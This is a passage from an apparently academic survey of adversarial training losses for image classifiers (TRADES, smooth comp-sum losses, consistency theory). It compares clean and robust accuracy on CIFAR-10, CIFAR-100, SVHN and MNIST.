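Suppose we minimise the natural error plus w times the boundary error. At w = 1, this sum is the adversarial error. On the stripes, the sum is w for the classifier that follows them and 1/2 for the constant classifier. Any w below 1/2 therefore favours the classifier that follows the stripes, even though it fails on every attacked input.

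A weight w above 1 on the boundary error can also favor a classifier with a higher adversarial error. A classifier with no natural error and a boundary error of 0.3 has a lower adversarial error than one with a natural error of 0.4 and no boundary error, but at w = 6 the second has the lower weighted error. The parameter 1/λ in TRADES plays a similar role, although it is not exactly such a weight because the two surrogate terms have different scales.

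Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of 1/λ with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network on MNIST. The table gives percentage accuracy on the original test images and under PGD attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST.

| 1/λ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
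| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On CIFAR-10, the stronger penalty lowers clean accuracy by 9.6 points and raises accuracy under attack by 24.1 points. On MNIST, it lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task. Robey used a different training method on CIFAR-10 with two network sizes and found that a higher trade-off parameter also lowered clean accuracy and raised accuracy under attack.

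These experiments show a trade-off for particular methods, but they don't prove that every method must face one on the same data. With two equally likely normal distributions of equal variance, the threshold halfway between the means minimises both standard and adversarial error whenever ε is less than half the distance between the means, so there is no trade-off. In the stripes example, no classifier can minimise both. Nobody knows whether natural images are closer to the normal distributions or the stripes.

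Published models also differ in how much clean accuracy they give up. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists entries from RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, as of March 2026. Two of them use the same architecture on CIFAR-10. One has 93.69 per cent clean accuracy and 63.89 per cent robust accuracy, and the other has 87.50 and 63.38 per cent. At least one of them is therefore well short of the best combination of clean and robust accuracy this architecture can reach.

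### Smooth adversarial comp-sum losses

Mao and colleagues start from the ρ-margin loss and try to make it easier to optimise. For K classes with scores f₁, …, f_K, their comp-sum losses have the form

$$\ell_q(f,x,y)=\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-(f_y(x)-f_j(x))}\Big),\qquad \Phi_q(u)=\frac{(1+u)^{1-q}-1}{1-q},$$

with Φ₁(u) = log(1 + u). Setting q = 1 gives cross-entropy, and q = 2 gives the mean absolute error. Replacing the exponential with the ρ-margin loss and letting the adversary choose the worst point gives

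$$\tilde\ell_q(f,x,y)=\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\Phi_q\Big(\sum_{j\ne y}\phi_\rho\big(f_y(x')-f_j(x')\big)\Big).$$

(The paper prints the difference between the scores with the opposite sign, which would make the loss smaller for mistakes.) With two classes and q = 0, this loss is the adversarial ρ-margin loss. For any number of classes, if an allowed perturbation causes a mistake, at least one term of the sum equals 1, so the loss is at least Φ_q(1).

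Mao and colleagues prove a linear H-consistency bound for this loss. The bound requires that the class H treat all labels alike and that, for every input, some model in H keep the K scores at least ρ apart and in the same order throughout the ε-ball around that input. A class of networks that can output any constant scores satisfies the second requirement.

The printed factor in the bound, Φ_q(1), is too small except at q = 0. With two classes and a single input whose label is certain, a model that the adversary can fool has an excess error of 1 and an excess surrogate loss of Φ_q(1), so the factor must be at least 1/Φ_q(1). For q = 1, this minimum is 1.44, while the printed factor is 0.69. A factor of 1/Φ_q(1) is also large enough for the bound to hold with two classes.

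This loss is flat for wrong predictions, so Mao and colleagues replace it with an upper bound in three steps:

1. They write the worst-case loss as the loss at x plus the increase that the adversary can cause.
2. The slope of Φ_q is at most 1 and that of φ_ρ at most 1/ρ. The increase is therefore at most 1/ρ times the total change in the K − 1 score differences. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(K − 1)/ρ times the Euclidean length of the change.
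3. Since φ_ρ(u) ≤ exp(−u/ρ), the loss at x is at most the ordinary comp-sum loss of f/ρ.

Let D(x) be the vector of differences f_y(x) − f_j(x) over all wrong classes j. The result is the smooth adversarial comp-sum loss

$$\ell_{\mathrm{smooth}}(f,x,y)=\ell_q(f/\rho,x,y)+\nu\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\big\|D(x')-D(x)\big\|_2,\qquad \nu\ge\frac{\sqrt{K-1}}{\rho}.$$

Like TRADES, it adds a penalty for instability to a loss on the original input. The penalty measures changes in the scores rather than the predicted probabilities.

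Mao and colleagues also state an H-consistency bound for the smooth loss, and *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* repeats the derivation. The right side of this bound is the smooth risk of f minus the lowest risk of the ρ-margin version, rather than the usual excess risk, so it need not approach 0 when training minimises the smooth loss.

For q between 0 and 1, the ball with two identical classes shows that the smooth loss is not consistent. The first term of the loss is convex in the difference between the two scores, so its average over two equally likely labels is lowest when the scores are equal. The penalty is never negative. If f_n is the difference between the scores, both terms approach their lowest values as n grows, yet the adversarial error remains 1. The derivation begins with a loss that is consistent for two classes, but making that loss easier to optimise restores the flat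 region around 0 that allows this failure.

### How the smooth losses compare with TRADES

The experiments compare the smooth loss with TRADES models by Gowal and colleagues, using the same architectures and training procedure. WRN-70-16 is a wide residual network with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width. Both sets of models were trained for 400 epochs against 10 steps of PGD, without extra or generated images. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. The attacks come from the AutoAttack benchmark, with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

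| Data set and network | TRADES, clean | Smooth loss, clean | TRADES, attacked | Smooth loss, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 85.34 | 86.16 | 57.05 | 57.77 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-20 | 85.21 | 85.59 | 56.70 | 57.41 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 84.33 | 84.50 | 55.19 | 55.79 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 60.56 | 63.10 | 29.93 | 31.05 |
| SVHN, WRN-34-20 | 93.03 | 93.98 | 57.84 | 58.13 |

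SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The smooth loss has the higher average in every comparison and takes a similar amount of computation per epoch. The gain under attack is 0.3 to 1.1 points, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.23 points over the three runs.

The gains were larger against 40 steps of PGD on the margin, between 1.4 and 2.4 points. Under AutoAttack, about half of each gain disappeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 85 per cent on SVHN, so some of the apparent improvement was resistance only to the weaker attack.

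The theory explains little of the improvement over TRADES. The experiments used ρ = ν = 1, but the derivation requires ν to be at least 3 for ten classes and almost 10 for a hundred, so the smooth loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the ρ-margin version. Mao and colleagues chose q = 0.4 for CIFAR-10 but report similar results with cross-entropy (q = 1). The improvement may therefore come from the different penalty, or from how well the default settings suit each method.

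### Losses behind current robust models

Recent work still treats cross-entropy adversarial training and TRADES as standard methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) tests additions to the network under both methods and under MART, a successor to TRADES. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) explains that TRADES pulls the predictions at x and x′ together even if the prediction at x is wrong, while MART handles correctly classified and misclassified inputs separately.

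With one such addition to a WRN-34-10, the lowest accuracy under any attack tested ranged from 48.1 to 50.2 per cent across the three training methods on CIFAR-10, and from 22.1 to 26.2 per cent on CIFAR-100. The paper's own change to the activations raised a ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.99 points without changing the loss.

RobustBench gives limited evidence about losses. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses 98 of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 models for the ℓ∞ radius 8/255, published between 2018 and 2024. It takes details such as the architecture and whether the model had additional training data from each entry, but not the training loss.

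According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a WRN-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on CIFAR-10, and a WRN-70-16 by Wang and colleagues ranks first on CIFAR-100 and fifth on CIFAR-10. Cui and colleagues trained a much smaller WRN-28-10 with IKL, a modified form of the KL divergence, and it ranks ninth on CIFAR-10 and fourth on CIFAR-100. IKL may have helped this model compete with larger ones, but the rankings don't separate its effect from the effects of the training data and the rest of the procedure.

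Comparisons are more useful when they hold more factors fixed. *Auto-ART* lists a WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues trained with additional unlabelled images, which has a clean accuracy of 91.10 per cent and a robust accuracy of 65.87 per cent. Their TRADES model with the same architecture but without these images reached a robust accuracy of 57.05 per cent.

| What changes | What stays the same | Difference in robust accuracy |
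|---|---|---|
| TRADES to smooth loss | network, data, training procedure | 0.6 to 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.1 on CIFAR-100, 0.3 on SVHN |
| Cross-entropy, TRADES or MART | WRN-34-10 with the same addition | up to 2.1 points on CIFAR-10, 4.1 on CIFAR-100 |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | TRADES, CIFAR-10 without extra data | 1.9 points |
| Additional unlabelled images | WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 8.8 points |

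On CIFAR-10, extra data made a much larger difference than the choice among these losses. The choice of loss mattered more on CIFAR-100, though the spread in results there comes from a single addition to the network.

The effect of tuning can also be mistaken for an effect of the loss. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a WRN-34-10, TRADES with 1/λ = 6 reached 56.6 per cent accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.0 per cent for Mądry and colleagues' network. With 1/λ = 1, TRADES reached only 49.1 per cent, and its clean accuracy was slightly higher than that network's. Raising 1/λ from 1 to 6, which lowers clean accuracy, therefore accounted for 7.5 points of the 9.6-point gain.

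### Whether convex losses are good enough

Practitioners may not worry that convex losses fail on special distributions, because these losses work well on real data. The theory partly supports this view. Convex losses that are consistent on clean data are also adversarially consistent if some classifier has no adversarial error, or if the data have a density and the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Convex losses also give much larger gradients on mistakes, and the CIFAR-100 results show how much small gradients can hurt training.

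But good benchmark results don't show that either condition holds for images, or that a trained model is close to the optimum. The best CIFAR-10 model in the comparison with TRADES still misclassifies 42 per cent of the attacked test images.

Its high error could come from too little data, too small a network, imperfect optimisation or the surrogate loss. Mao and colleagues suspect that generalisation from training images to new ones is a key remaining problem, and the 8.8-point gain from unlabelled images also suggests this. A consistent loss wouldn't solve the generalisation problem, because consistency compares risks on the whole data distribution and assumes that training can minimise them.

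None of the gains in the table can be credited to consistency. Cross-entropy, the KL version of TRADES and the smooth comp-sum losses with q up to 1 all fail on the ball with two identical classes, and no model in these comparisons was trained with a loss known to satisfy C_φ\*(1/2) < φ(0). A fair test would start from one network trained with cross-entropy and continue training it on the same data, once with cross-entropy and once with a shifted sigmoid, tuning both with equal effort. It should include data on which the adversary can create ties, because the theory predicts an advantage for the shifted sigmoid there.
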